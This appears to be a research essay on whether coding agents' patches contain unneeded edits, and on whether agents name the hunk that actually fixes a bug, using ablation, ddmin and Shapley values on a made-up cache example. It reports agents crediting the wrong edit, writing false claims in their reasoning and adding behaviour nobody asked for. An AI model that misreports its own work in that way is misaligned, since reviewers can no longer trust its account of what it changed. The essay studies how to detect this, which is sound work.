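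Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that debugging would account for at least 40% of unneeded hunks, and said they would abandon it if the share was below 15%. Across all kinds of hunk, the share was 25.7%, between the two thresholds. Almost all of that came from tests that agents wrote while reproducing the bug. The researchers then changed the measure to count only code hunks, and the share was 3.9%. Changing a measure after registering it is usually a bad sign, but they had a good reason, because the oracle can't grade test hunks.

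This seems to directly contradict Mathai and colleagues, who describe surplus code as "speculative edits, abandoned hypotheses, and temporary changes". The disagreement is partly about terminology. In the kernel memory leak, the agent may well have meant each of its two failed rounds of edits as a real fix. Mathai and colleagues treat those edits as leftovers from the search, but under the other study's labels they could easily count as applying the fix, which would add to the 83%.

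So the 3.9% rules out debug logs and throwaway experiments as a major source of unneeded code in these patches. It doesn't rule out failed attempts at a fix. Other results bear on that more directly:

- Revision steps wrote only 1,512 of about 15,200 code hunks. If failed attempts were common, we would expect more revising. Even if all unneeded code from revisions counts as search, the total share rises only to 14.8%.
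- Most of the surplus is already there when the agent's own tests first pass. Taking 3,031 patches back to that point reduced the number of code hunks from 7,419 to 7,269. This fits a search that leaves debris behind, but it fits a fix that was too large from the start equally well.
- Of the unneeded hunks that the probes covered, 44.6% add behaviour that the developers did not add. An abandoned attempt could do that too, but it is what we would expect if agents mostly build more than the issue asks for.

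The opposing evidence comes from older agents. When Mathai and colleagues trimmed kernel patches, removing whole rounds of editing accounted for between about a third and two-thirds of the total reduction, depending on the agent. A round that can be removed whole is quite likely to be a failed attempt, though it could also be an addition made after the fix. Luo and colleagues found that systems that repeatedly revise their patches change, on average, about five times as many lines as the developers, compared with about twice as many for systems that don't revise. This also fits the search explanation, but the two kinds of system differ in many other ways, and the line counts include leftover tests and scripts.

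I suspect both accounts are right about the agents they cover. A kernel bug may take several half-hour test runs to fix, which gives an agent many chances to make failed attempts. The newer models on SWE-bench Verified mostly seem to find a working fix early but write more code than it needs. Checking whether the tests failed right after the agent wrote each unneeded hunk would settle the question. Both groups have the trajectories to do this.

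### Experiments that became the fix

The same table shows that agents wrote 182 of the needed code hunks while trying out a hypothesis. Goel and colleagues do not discuss this number much, but it matters more for diagnosis. These edits seem to have started as experiments, and the patch can't pass without them. They make up 60% of the code hunks that agents wrote while testing a hypothesis and that survived into the final patch. Adding the 76 needed hunks from steps that reproduce the bug gives 258, or 2.3% of all needed code hunks.

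DeepSWE has more of them. There, 494 of the 572 surviving code hunks from hypothesis steps are needed, or 86%.

This is the closest we have to a large-scale count of experimental edits that turned out to be the fix. In these patches, we might expect an agent to credit the wrong edit. For example, an agent might change a default value to test an idea, forget about it, and then write what it considers the real solution. If the tests depend on the changed default, the hunk that fixes the failure is one the agent never considered a fix.

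But the count doesn't show how often that happens, and it could be too high or too low. The replay credits each line to the last step that wrote it, so an experiment that the agent later retyped as part of its solution counts as applying the fix. The labelling model also saw the agent's final message and was told to use the "fix" label only for changes that the agent treats as part of its intended solution. If an agent tried something, saw it work and then described it as the fix, the model could therefore have labelled the experiment as a fix. Both effects would make 182 too low.

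Labelling mistakes could make the figure too high. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, relabelled 10,000 of the steps and disagreed with the first about whether a step was debugging in 10.9% of them. Steps that apply the fix produced over 13,000 code hunks, so mislabelling even 1% of those as experiments would add 130 hunks, of which about 98 would be needed at the usual rate. No person has checked the labels. A needed hunk may also be an import or a helper function that the real fix relies on, which an agent could reasonably leave out of its explanation.

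The 182 hunks are few enough to read. For each one, someone could compare the agent's final message with the ablation result and see whether the agent credited that hunk, credited another one, or mentioned both.

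## Comparing the working hunk with the named hunk: a worked example

Comparing an agent's final message with an ablation requires only the patch split into hunks, the message, and a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. It is safer to decide which hunk the agent named before running the ablation, because someone who already knows which hunk the test depends on will tend to read a vague message as naming that hunk. For example, "I corrected the cache handling" could describe almost any edit near a cache.

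### The procedure

1. Read the agent's final message and write down each hunk it presents as the fix, along with the sentence that names it.
2. Run the test several times on the faulty program and on the fully patched one, to confirm that the first fails with the reported symptom and the second passes.
3. Revert each hunk by itself and rerun the test. If the test fails, note whether the original symptom came back or something else went wrong.
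4. Revert all the named hunks together and run the test. Then apply only the named hunks to the faulty program and run it again.

In a study of many patches, the people who do step 1 should never see the test results. Goel and colleagues, who have yet to collect their human labels, similarly plan to show annotators the issue and the patch but not the ablation result, the kind of step that wrote the hunk, or the model's name. The annotators will also see labels suggested by two language models, which may sway them.

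Step 3 puts every hunk in one of four groups:

| | Needed | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Named** | The test depends on the edit the agent credits, which supports the diagnosis. | Either the edit does nothing for this test, or another hunk does the same job. |
| **Unnamed** | The agent left out something the test depends on. It may be the real fix, or an edit that only keeps the program running. | This fits the diagnosis, though the hunk may still matter for behaviour the test does not check. |

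A hunk that is named but unneeded is the hardest to interpret, and step 4 is mainly there for this case. With both runs in hand, the possibilities are:

| Test without the named hunks | Test with only the named hunks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The named hunks contain the working fix. |
| Fails | Fails | The fix also needs an unnamed hunk. |
| Passes | Passes | The named hunks contain a fix, and the patch has another one. |
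| Passes | Fails | The named hunks do not fix the failure by themselves, and the patch does not need them. |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the agent credited the wrong edit, but only if the program ran and showed the original symptom. If it crashed instead, the named hunk may just be missing an import or a helper function.

Some messages name several hunks. Step 4 treats them as a group, and step 3 then shows which of them matter. If an agent names three hunks and only one is needed for the test to pass, the diagnosis is partly right. A study could report the share of named hunks that are needed and the share of needed hunks that the agent named. It should report both, because an agent could get a perfect score on the second by naming every hunk.

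Other messages describe only the new behaviour ("renamed users now appear correctly") and name no hunk. These belong in a separate count because there is no claim to check. If someone asked the agent afterwards which hunk is the fix, its answer would be a new statement, not the diagnosis that came with the patch.

A study should also leave out patches with a single code hunk, because an agent will almost certainly name the right hunk when there is only one. Some agreement is due to chance even in larger patches. For example, a random guess among the four hunks of the parse_date patch would be right a quarter of the time.

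### An old name in the cache

In this made-up example, a program looks up users' names in a database and caches each one for 300 seconds. After someone renames a user, the program still shows the old name.

```python
import logging
import time

log = logging.getLogger(__name__)
names = {1: "Ann"}     # stands in for the database
cache = {}             # maps an id, as text, to (name, time stored)
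CACHE_TTL = 300        # lifetime of an entry, in seconds

def get_name(user_id):
    key = str(user_id)
    if key in cache:
        name, stored = cache[key]
        if time.monotonic() - stored < CACHE_TTL:
            return name
    name = names[user_id]
    cache[key] = (name, time.monotonic())
    return name

def rename(user_id, new_name):
    names[user_id] = new_name

def test_rename():
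    assert get_name(1) == "Ann"
    rename(1, "Anna")
    assert get_name(1) == "Anna"
```

The agent submits three hunks with this message: "Renaming a user did not clear the cached name. I fixed this by deleting the cache entry in rename. I also tidied the cache settings and added a log line."

| Hunk | Edit | Agent's description |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adds `cache.pop(user_id, None)` at the end of rename | The fix |
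| B | Changes CACHE_TTL from 300 to 0 | Tidying |
| C | Adds `log.info("loading name for %s", user_id)` before the database lookup | A log line |

The agent is right about the cause. The first lookup caches "Ann", rename changes only the database, and the second lookup returns the cached "Ann" because the entry is less than 300 seconds old.

But hunk A does nothing. The cache uses text keys, so Ann's entry is stored under "1", but hunk A tries to delete the entry under the integer 1. That entry doesn't exist, and the second argument, None, prevents Python from raising an error. Hunk B makes the test pass. It sets the cache lifetime to zero, so no entry is ever fresh enough to use and every lookup goes to the database.

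With three hunks there are only eight combinations to test:

| Hunks applied | Test |
|---|---|
| None | Fails |
| A | Fails |
| B | Passes |
| C | Fails |
| A and B | Passes |
| A and C | Fails |
| B and C | Passes |
| A, B and C | Passes |

The test passes exactly when B is present. A is named but not needed, B is needed but not named, and C is neither. The test still passes when A is removed from the patch, and applying A alone leaves the old name on the screen, so the agent credited the wrong edit.

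But the agent's diagnosis includes a claim about the cause as well as one about the edit, and these runs contradict only the claim about the edit. To check the claim about the cause, we can write the edit that the diagnosis implies and try it alone. When we change hunk A to `cache.pop(str(user_id), None)` and apply it without B or C, the test passes. This supports the agent's account of the cause and suggests that its mistake was in the repair.

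If a reviewer asks the agent to drop the tidying, the bug comes back, but if the reviewer accepts the whole patch, the program never uses its cache. The better patch corrects hunk A and leaves the lifetime at 300.

### Three variations

Small changes to this patch cause trouble for simple ablation:

- **Redundant hunks.** The agent writes hunk A correctly and still sets the lifetime to zero in B.
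- **Joint hunks.** The agent leaves the lifetime alone, so there is no hunk B. Hunk A now calls a helper function, forget, which a new hunk D defines. The helper deletes the entry under the correct key.
- **Compensating hunks.** Hunks A and B are as first submitted, but the log line in C writes to audit_log, which does not exist in the faulty program. A new hunk E defines it.

We can analyse each patch in three ways: by reverting one hunk at a time, by running ddmin to shrink the patch, or by calculating Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory and divide credit for a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are hunks and the result is a passing test. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) uses Shapley values to explain why a calculated value, such as a person's credit score, changed between two dates.

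To calculate the values, take the hunks in some order and add them to the faulty program one by one. Each hunk gets 1 if adding it turns a failing test into a passing one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the result stays the same. A hunk's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. Without listing the orders, the value for a hunk h in a patch P of n hunks is

φ(h) = Σ [O(X ∪ {h}) − O(X)] / (n × binom(n − 1, |X|))

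where the sum runs over every set X of the other hunks, and binom(n − 1, |X|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as X. The values always add up to O(P) − O(∅), which is 1 for a patch that fixes the failure. A hunk that never changes the result gets 0.

| Patch | The test passes with | Needed when reverted singly | ddmin returns | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | B | B | B | A 0, B 1, C 0 |
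| Redundant | A or B | None | A or B, depending on the order | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 0 |
| Joint | A and D | A, D | A, D | A 1/2, D 1/2, C 0 |
| Compensating | B, as long as E accompanies C | B, E | B | A 0, B 5/6, C −1/6, E 1/3 |

### Redundant hunks

With hunk A corrected, the agent's message is accurate. But the test still passes when either A or B alone is reverted, because the other hunk fixes the failure. Someone who stopped at step 3 would list all three hunks as unneeded and might conclude that A does nothing, as in the original patch. Applying A by itself distinguishes the two cases, because the test passes with the corrected version and fails with the original.

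Reverting all the hunks labeled unneeded together also exposes the problem. For the redundant patch, this restores the faulty program and the test fails, so at least one of those hunks must matter.

Here ddmin is misleading in a different way, because it returns a single sufficient hunk, and which one depends on the order of the list. Hunk B comes first in the file, so ddmin returns B if the tool lists hunks in file order. If we compared only that result with the message, we would conclude that the agent had named the wrong hunk. With the list reversed, ddmin returns A, which matches the message. Repeating the search, as Zeller did for the compiler options, solves this problem. After we remove B from the patch, the second search finds A.

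Shapley values give both hunks credit, but they don't show which hunks are safe to delete. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes the same problem in checklists for grading AI output, where an answer fails if it misses any one check. If every answer that misses one check also misses another, deleting the first check changes no verdict, even though Shapley values give it some credit.

### Joint hunks

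When A calls the helper in D, the test needs both hunks to pass. Without A, the program runs but shows the old name, whereas without D it crashes inside `rename` because `forget` does not exist. That crash would count as unresolved in delta debugging.

D is part of the fix itself, because it defines the helper that deletes the cache entry, and A only calls that helper. The crash hides this, but we can test it by replacing the helper with a stub, an empty function with the same name. The program then runs but shows the old name again, so the fix needs the code inside the helper, not just a function for A to call. If the test had passed with the stub, D would have been needed only to keep the program running.

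A message that names either A or D is reasonable here, and a study would do better to treat the pair as a single edit. Tools for splitting patches might help find such pairs. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, the new method divided agent patches into a median of eight commits, and the code ran after every one. Ablation requires more than this, because the program may still break if someone removes an earlier commit and keeps the later ones.

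### Compensating hunks

Hunks C and E are unrelated to the renaming bug. But without E, the first lookup crashes at the log line, so reverting single hunks marks E as needed. The sorting in step 3 then wrongly suggests that the agent left part of the fix out of its message. The agent only left out E, which repairs its own log line.

To correct this, we revert the unneeded hunks first and then retest the rest. The test still passes after we revert C, and with C gone, it also passes after we revert E. Running ddmin does this automatically and returns B alone. In the joint patch, reverting D also causes a crash, but D is still needed after the log line is removed.

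In Zeller's terms, this patch is not monotone, because B passes alone and fails when we add C. C has a negative Shapley value for the same reason, since adding it breaks a passing program in one of the six orders for B, C and E (B, then C, then E). Hunk E turns a failing test into a passing one in two of the six orders, so it gets a third of the credit for fixing the bug, although it does not fix it.

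A hunk with a Shapley value of zero may therefore still be relevant. If some hunks can break the program, a hunk could help when applied in some orders and do harm in others, and these effects could average to zero.

### "Either" and "both" look the same

A and B have the same Shapley values in the redundant patch as in the joint patch, even though either hunk alone fixes the bug in the redundant patch and both are needed in the joint one. The credit goes to whichever of the two is applied first in the redundant patch and whichever is applied second in the joint patch. Each hunk comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so its value is one half in both patches. The values therefore cannot show whether it is safe to remove one of the two.

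Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, measure how pairs of inputs work together. For two hunks g and h, the measure starts from

O({g, h}) − O({g}) − O({h}) + O(∅)

For the redundant patch this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the joint patch it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative result means the hunks duplicate each other, a positive result means they depend on each other, and zero means they do not interact. The full index averages this difference over all orders, because other hunks can change it. In these two patches the log line never affects the outcome, so the average equals the single calculation.

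Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews another measure that separates the two cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. In Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 11–0, five votes have to switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has responsibility 1. Applied to hunks, the measure gives A and B 1/2 each in the redundant patch, since one has to be reverted before the outcome depends on the other. In the joint patch it gives A and D 1 each. But it also gives E full responsibility in the compensating patch, the same mistake that reverting single hunks makes.

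There seems to be little reason to calculate any of these scores for a single patch, because the pass and fail results behind them already show which combinations of hunks work, which is what a reviewer needs to know. The scores may be more useful for summarising many patches, as long as the study also reports how the hunks interact.

### How many runs it takes

The procedure needs at most n + 2 ablation runs for a patch with n hunks: one for each hunk, one without the named hunks and one with only the named hunks. A patch with 20 hunks therefore needs at most 22 runs, before any repeats. Testing every combination of ten hunks, other than all or none, takes 1,022 runs, or about 17 hours at a minute each.

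Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all those combinations, so the running time depends on how long each evaluation takes. Budhathoki and colleagues report finishing within minutes for up to 30 inputs, but their functions run faster than a test suite. *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) calculates Shapley values for edits to a sentence and treats more than 11 edits as impractical.

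For larger numbers, both use random samples instead. Trying 100 random orders of 20 hunks, at up to 19 runs each, takes up to 1,900 runs, or about 32 hours. The estimate for a hunk whose true value is one half would typically be within about 0.05 of it. If adding a hunk never breaks a passing program, exactly one hunk in each order turns failure into success, and a binary search finds it in five runs. This reduces the total to 500 runs, or a little over eight hours, but we would need to know in advance that the patch has no compensating hunks.

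### Flaky tests

A flaky test gives different results on the same code. If a test fails at random in one run out of twenty, and we revert ten unneeded hunks one at a time and run the test once for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will look needed. If we instead run the test three times for each hunk and call the hunk needed only when all three runs fail, that chance falls to about one in 800.

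Intermittent bugs can cause the opposite mistake, where the hunk that fixes the failure looks unnecessary. If the original failure shows up in half of all runs, reverting the real fix will still give a pass half the time, and it takes five clean runs to bring the risk of missing it down to 3%. If the failure shows up in one run out of twenty, it takes 59 clean runs to get below 5%. When the runs disagree and more runs don't settle it, it is better to leave the hunk unclassified than to take a majority vote.

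Repeated runs also have to start from the same state. The test in the cache example leaves "Anna" in the database, so running it twice in one Python process makes the fully patched program fail at the first assertion. Starting a new process for each run avoids this. Timing can also change the result. If the original cache lifetime were one second, the entry could expire between the two lookups on a slow machine, and the faulty program would pass.

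Goel and colleagues prune a patch with the agent's own tests only if those tests pass twice in a row on the full patch, with the same number passing each time. Each later variant must also match that number, which catches variants where some tests silently fail to run. But two runs are a weak check for randomness, since a test that fails one time in twenty passes both runs about 90% of the time.

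Rerunning the full patch as often as the variants gives an ablation a useful baseline for noise. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* uses the same kind of baseline. Its graders changed between 2.1% and 3.5% of their answers when the same check appeared in a shorter or longer checklist, but they also changed up to 3.2% when a single checklist was rerun, so most of the difference could be noise.

### Planted bugs

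In a real patch, nobody knows for certain which hunk is the fix, so it is hard to tell how often this kind of analysis goes wrong. One solution is to break a working program on purpose, which *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) does on a large scale.

A language model changes one line of a correct program, and the benchmark keeps the result only if the tests fail. For bugs of two to four lines, the benchmark also tries every partial repair and discards the bug if any passes. For longer bugs in real projects, it tries only single-line repairs. It then combines up to four bugs in one program, placing them several lines apart so they are less likely to affect each other.

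Scoring a model's patch is itself an ablation. To find out whether the model fixed bug i, the benchmark applies the known fixes for all the other bugs, plus the model's edit for bug i, and runs the tests. The result F_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With k bugs, the scores are:

recall = (1/k) Σ F_i

precision = Σ F_i s_i / (number of lines the model changed)

Here s_i is the length of the shortest continuous piece of the model's edit that still fixes bug i, up to a limit slightly above the length of the known fix. If a program has two single-line bugs and a model fixes both but changes ten lines, its recall is 1 and its precision is 2/10, even though every test passes.

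The results below come from 5,751 programs with single-line bugs and 484 with longer ones. The prompts told the models to make minimal edits.

| Model | Bugs | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Single-line | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
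| Claude Opus 4.7 | Longer | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Longer | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Longer | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

The single-line scores are somewhat low because the benchmark deliberately excluded 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. On the full set, GPT-5.1-Codex has a precision of 50.3%. Letting models see the tests and try again raised recall but not precision, and Claude Code's precision was only about 50%.

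These figures look much worse than the necessity scores that Goel and colleagues found, but the benchmark counts lines, while Goel and colleagues count hunks. If a model rewrites a whole function to fix one line, its patch scores perfectly by hunk and near zero by line.

A manual inspection of 240 imperfect patches from the benchmark also shows how the ablation can fail. Among patches that passed the tests, 16.5% had imperfect recall. In 70% of those cases, the model had fixed the bug, but its edit differed too much from the known fix for the scoring program to match them. In another 20%, the bug had more than one minimal fix and the model chose a different one, and in 10% the planted bugs affected each other. So even planted bugs don't always have a single right answer. The paper puts the accuracy of its recall score above 97.5%, which seems too high if unmatched correct repairs count as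 errors.

Among the patches that failed the tests, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but broke something else. A failing patch can therefore contain a working fix, and reverting the harmful hunk would reveal it. The tests appear sound, since LeetCode, a programming site with much larger hidden test suites, rejected only four of 216 patches that passed them.

It is less clear how closely the benchmark's bugs resemble real ones. Experienced programmers could not reliably tell them from the bugs in DebugBench, getting 55% right where guessing would give 50%. The paper presents this as a sign that its bugs look natural, but elsewhere describes DebugBench as synthetic too.

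The benchmark does not compare models' explanations with their edits. Testing the procedure in this section would require planted patches as well as planted bugs. Someone could take a known fix and add a dead edit like hunk A, a second working fix, a helper function, or a log line that breaks the program plus the edit that repairs it. They would also write a message crediting one of the hunks, sometimes correctly. Another person would then apply the procedure without knowing the answer, and the error rate for each kind of patch would show how far to trust the procedure on real patches.

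## What agents say about their own edits

Searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no study that compares the hunks an agent names as the fix with ablation results on real agent patches, though they would have missed one published only on a blog or company website. Several recent studies make similar comparisons, checking agents' explanations against the text of a patch, test results for single hunks, or facts about the program.

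### Explanations judged as text

In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations that three repair systems gave for their patches, and labelled each one by hand as correct or incorrect. One example is a Java function that returns stored text without checking whether it exists. One system explained this correctly and added the missing check. Another system's explanation, from ThinkRepair, attributed the bug to returning the text at all, which is usually correct. ThinkRepair's patch was also wrong, but it passed every available test.

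Labelling explanations by hand is slow, so Nguyen Tung and colleagues built MetaReJ, a tool to find the wrong ones. It rewrites the faulty program in ways that either preserve the bug or change it, and asks the same model to explain how to fix each version. It then asks the model which of those explanations apply to the original program. If the answers contradict each other, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong.

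On average, 92% of the explanations the tool flagged were wrong, and it flagged 64% of the wrong ones. Together with the tool's overall correlation score of 0.39, these averages suggest that roughly three-quarters of all the explanations were wrong. The 92% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because flagging every explanation would have been right about 75% of the time.

The labels also don't show which edit fixes the failure. In the cache example, the agent correctly explained that renaming a user left the old name in the cache, so a person might well label the explanation correct even though the edit the agent credited does nothing.

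Studies of pull requests have a similar gap. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are consistently close in meaning to their code changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from agents with 6,618 from people. Agents' commit messages scored slightly higher than people's on similarity of meaning (0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request summaries scored slightly lower (0.86 against 0.88).

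A high similarity score shows that the description and the patch are about the same thing. "I fixed this by deleting the cache entry in rename" accurately describes hunk A, so it would get the same high score whether or not hunk A fixed the failure.

### Asking models to justify every hunk

Goel and colleagues asked models about individual hunks and could check the answers against their ablation results. They first wrote a prompt for an agent about to submit its patch. The agent would see its complete diff, state in one line why each hunk is required to resolve the issue, and remove every hunk it could not justify. They never ran this version, but adapted it to finished patches. Each model received the issue and the patch but no tools, so it could not run tests or open other files.

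Seventeen models audited 6,345 patches with 13,729 code hunks. Most audited their own patches, but three models were no longer available, so a closely related model audited each one's patches.

The models dropped 1,238 code hunks, about 9% of the total. Goel and colleagues graded the drops using both the task tests and their behavioural probes, and judged 813 (65.7%) correct. The models kept another 1,478 unneeded hunks, so they dropped only 35.5% of the unneeded ones.

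They were at least selective about what they dropped:

| Kind of code hunk | Share the models dropped |
|---|---|
| The task tests need it | 2.6% |
| The tests don't need it, but the developers' version behaves the same way | 14.7% |
| The tests don't need it, and the developers' version lacks the behaviour it adds | 40.5% |

A reviewer would most want help with the hunks in the last row, and the models still kept about 60% of them. Unneeded hunks typically raise or suppress an error on inputs close to the one in the issue. A plausible one-line reason for such code is easy to write, but finding out that nobody asked for it, or that the rest of the program already handles the case, may require reading files that the models could not open.

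A model's justification is therefore weak evidence that a hunk is needed. Of all the audited code hunks, 75% are needed to pass the task tests, compared with 81% of those that the models justified and kept. Both figures include thousands of patches with a single code hunk, where the models had almost no chance of making a mistake.

Goel and colleagues report that the models' drops broke 1.8% of the patches they regraded. That is at most about 114 patches, which is surprisingly few given that the models dropped 266 hunks that each make the tests fail when reverted alone. Some of those hunks may have supported only other surplus code, such as a helper function whose only call is in an unneeded hunk. Reverting the helper alone breaks the program, so single-hunk ablation wrongly counts it as needed, even though a model can drop both the helper and the call without harm. Goel and colleagues don't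 report how often this happened.

These answers are limited evidence of whether a model can name the hunk that fixes the failure, mainly because the models were asked which hunks are required. A model can truthfully call an import, a helper function and the fix itself "required", so its answers don't identify one hunk as the fix. The answers are also new statements about a finished patch, and may differ from the diagnosis the agent submitted with it. The grading covers only the decision to keep or drop each hunk. If a model kept the type guard in the parse_date patch because it "stops the crash on empty strings", the grading would record an unneeded hunk but not the false explanation.

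Those one-line reasons would be worth reading because each is a claim about a specific hunk for which Goel and colleagues already have the test result. A natural follow-up is to ask the same models which single hunk makes the failing test pass, and to score their answers on patches with several code hunks.

In the same study, agents wrote 86% of the code hunks in steps labelled as applying the fix, so that label is much too broad to replace an agent's own answer about which hunk fixes the failure.

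### Faulty claims in the reasoning

An agent can misunderstand a bug long before it writes its final message. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before each action. They used four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, because companies usually hide this text for their commercial models. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which gave 400 trajectories.

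The study examined claims about the task that someone could check without looking at the agent's edits, such as how the existing code behaves, what the task requires, and whether a proposed mechanism would meet a requirement. It deliberately excluded claims about the agent's own changes, including those that name a hunk. In the cache example, the study would cover "the cache uses integer keys" but not "deleting the entry in rename fixed it."

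GPT-5.6 Luna extracted the claims from each step of reasoning, with the task and the latest tool output as context. It restated each claim as a separate sentence and quoted the words that supported it. Its input did not include the developers' patch or the test results, which might have influenced what it picked out. This produced 76,537 claims, or about 191 per trajectory. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 2,149 and found that 93.3% were correctly extracted and classified.

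An agent running the same model then investigated each claim in a fresh copy of the original project. It could read and run the code and consult libraries' official documentation, and it had to cite evidence for calling a claim true or false. It judged 81.8% of the claims true and 11.2% false, and left the rest undecided. The researchers checked 896 of the claims it had judged false and agreed with 86.3% of those judgments. From this they estimate that at least 9.6% of all claims were false. The estimate is a minimum because nobody looked for false claims that the agent had missed.

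The models' claims about requirements were false less often (5.5%) than their claims about existing code (13.5%) or about how a fix would work (14.7%).

A false claim in the reasoning is a poor sign of failure, because 205 of the 212 successful trajectories (96.7%) also contained at least one. Failed trajectories had more false claims on average (25.2 against 17.9), but mostly because they contained more claims overall. Some false claims did no harm because the agent later discovered the mistake, or because the patch did not depend on the code in question. In one task for the qutebrowser web browser, a model claimed that every entry in a list of website workarounds used an automatically generated name. This was false for one existing entry, but the patch worked because the entry the model added did use a generated name.

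### Tracing defects to claims

To find the false claims that mattered, Wang and colleagues started with the 188 failed patches. For each patch, one of two researchers edited it further so that it passed the tests and met the task's requirements, which pinpointed its defects. The researcher then read the agent's whole chain of thought, looking for false claims related to those defects. A claim counted as "key" if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect.

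They found 182 key claims, in 127 of the 188 failed trajectories (67.6%). About one in 26 false claims in the failed trajectories was key.

One of them comes from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The task was to reserve certain tags for privileged users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash considered whether to treat tags as case-sensitive, wrote "Probably exact", and moved on. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag "locked".

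To test the link between a claim and a defect, Wang and colleagues replayed each failed trajectory up to the moment before submission. They sent the agent a message correcting one key claim and asked it to revise its patch. Restarting at the step where the claim first appeared might have produced a completely different patch, which would be hard to compare with the original. The results for the 182 single corrections were:

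| Result of correcting one claim | Replays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the linked defect | 162 | 89.0% |
| The revised patch passed more tests | 34 | 18.7% |
| The revised patch resolved the task | 21 | 11.5% |

The large drop after the first row occurs because many patches had other defects as well, and because some of the repaired defects were in behaviour that the tests don't check, as in NodeBB. Correcting all of a trajectory's key claims in one message resolved 22 of the 188 failed tasks.

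Wang and colleagues conclude that the key claims caused the defects, and note that the revisions were small and targeted. The median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. But the correction also gives the agent new information about where its patch is wrong, and the person choosing which claim to correct had already worked out how to repair the patch. An agent might use that information to fix the defect even if the original claim didn't cause it.

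Wang and colleagues describe no control replays, such as sending a similar message about a defect that has no false claim behind it, or simply asking the agent to check its patch again. The researchers who chose the claims also judged whether the new patches fixed the defects. The 89.0% is good evidence that agents can use a specific correction, but weaker evidence about where the defects came from.

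In the other 61 failed trajectories, the researchers found no key claim. Sometimes the reasoning was correct but the edit was wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 planned to move a function called solr_update into a new file, deleted it from the old file, and never added it to the new one. The cache example is a similar mistake if the agent knew the keys were text and forgot to convert the user's number. Checking the agent's claims would not reveal such a mistake, but running the code would.

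### Changing the claim and changing the code

Correcting a claim and reverting a hunk are different experiments. Reverting a hunk changes only the code and involves no model, so with a stable test the result is the same every time and shows whether the test depends on that edit. Correcting a claim changes what the agent has read. The agent then writes new code, which may alter several hunks or add a new one, so the result depends on how well the agent uses the correction.

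Suppose the agent in the cache example wrongly believed that the cache used integer keys. If we told it that the keys are text, it would probably rewrite hunk A to delete the right entry. The test already passed because hunk B had set the cache lifetime to zero, and it would still pass after the correction. So the test results from the replay would show neither that the correction helped nor that B had been making the test pass. Reverting B from the original patch would show B's effect in one run, but it would not explain why hunk A failed. Correcting the agent's claim would give us a good clue about that.

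The two experiments also start from different patches. Ablation as described here requires a patch that passes, while Wang and colleagues replayed only patches that failed, so their 89.0% figure doesn't measure how often agents credit the wrong edit in a successful patch.

Future work could trace each hunk back to the reasoning that motivated it and flag the hunks that the reasoning never discusses. Combined with an ablation, this would show whether the tests depend on edits that the agent never explained. It would come much closer to showing how the model arrived at an edit, but it would not show this directly, because a chain of thought is not always a faithful record of what the model computed.

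### Diagnoses that help without locating the fault

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to be careful about concluding that a diagnosis located the fault just because an agent repaired the bug after reading it. Zeller, who introduced delta debugging, is a co-author.

A tool called FORECAST produces the diagnoses in this study from test runs, without a language model. It runs the failing tests and related passing tests and records what the program does, such as which branches it takes, what values its variables have and which functions it calls. It picks out the observations that best separate failing runs from passing ones and lists up to ten of them in the order they occur. It adds this list, called a cause chain, to the issue before the agent starts work.

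In one example, a small calculator returns 5 for 2 − 3 because its subtraction code adds the numbers. None of the four entries in the cause chain refers to the faulty line. A passing test, 1 − 0, also runs that line and gets the right answer because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result. But one entry shows that a failing run called the subtraction code from inside a multiplication, which no passing run did. An agent that follows this lead will soon find the bug.

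Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST with five agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents resolved 48.5% of the tasks without the diagnosis and 70.9% with it. With Qwen3.5, they resolved 31.2% without it and 56.1% with it.

They then took two samples of 50 tasks that agents had solved with the diagnosis, and compared the cause chains with the known faults. At least one entry was on the path to the fault in 16 chains from one sample and 12 from the other. Another nine in each sample had an entry in a file the developers changed, but away from the code they changed. The remaining 25 and 29 had no entry near the fault.

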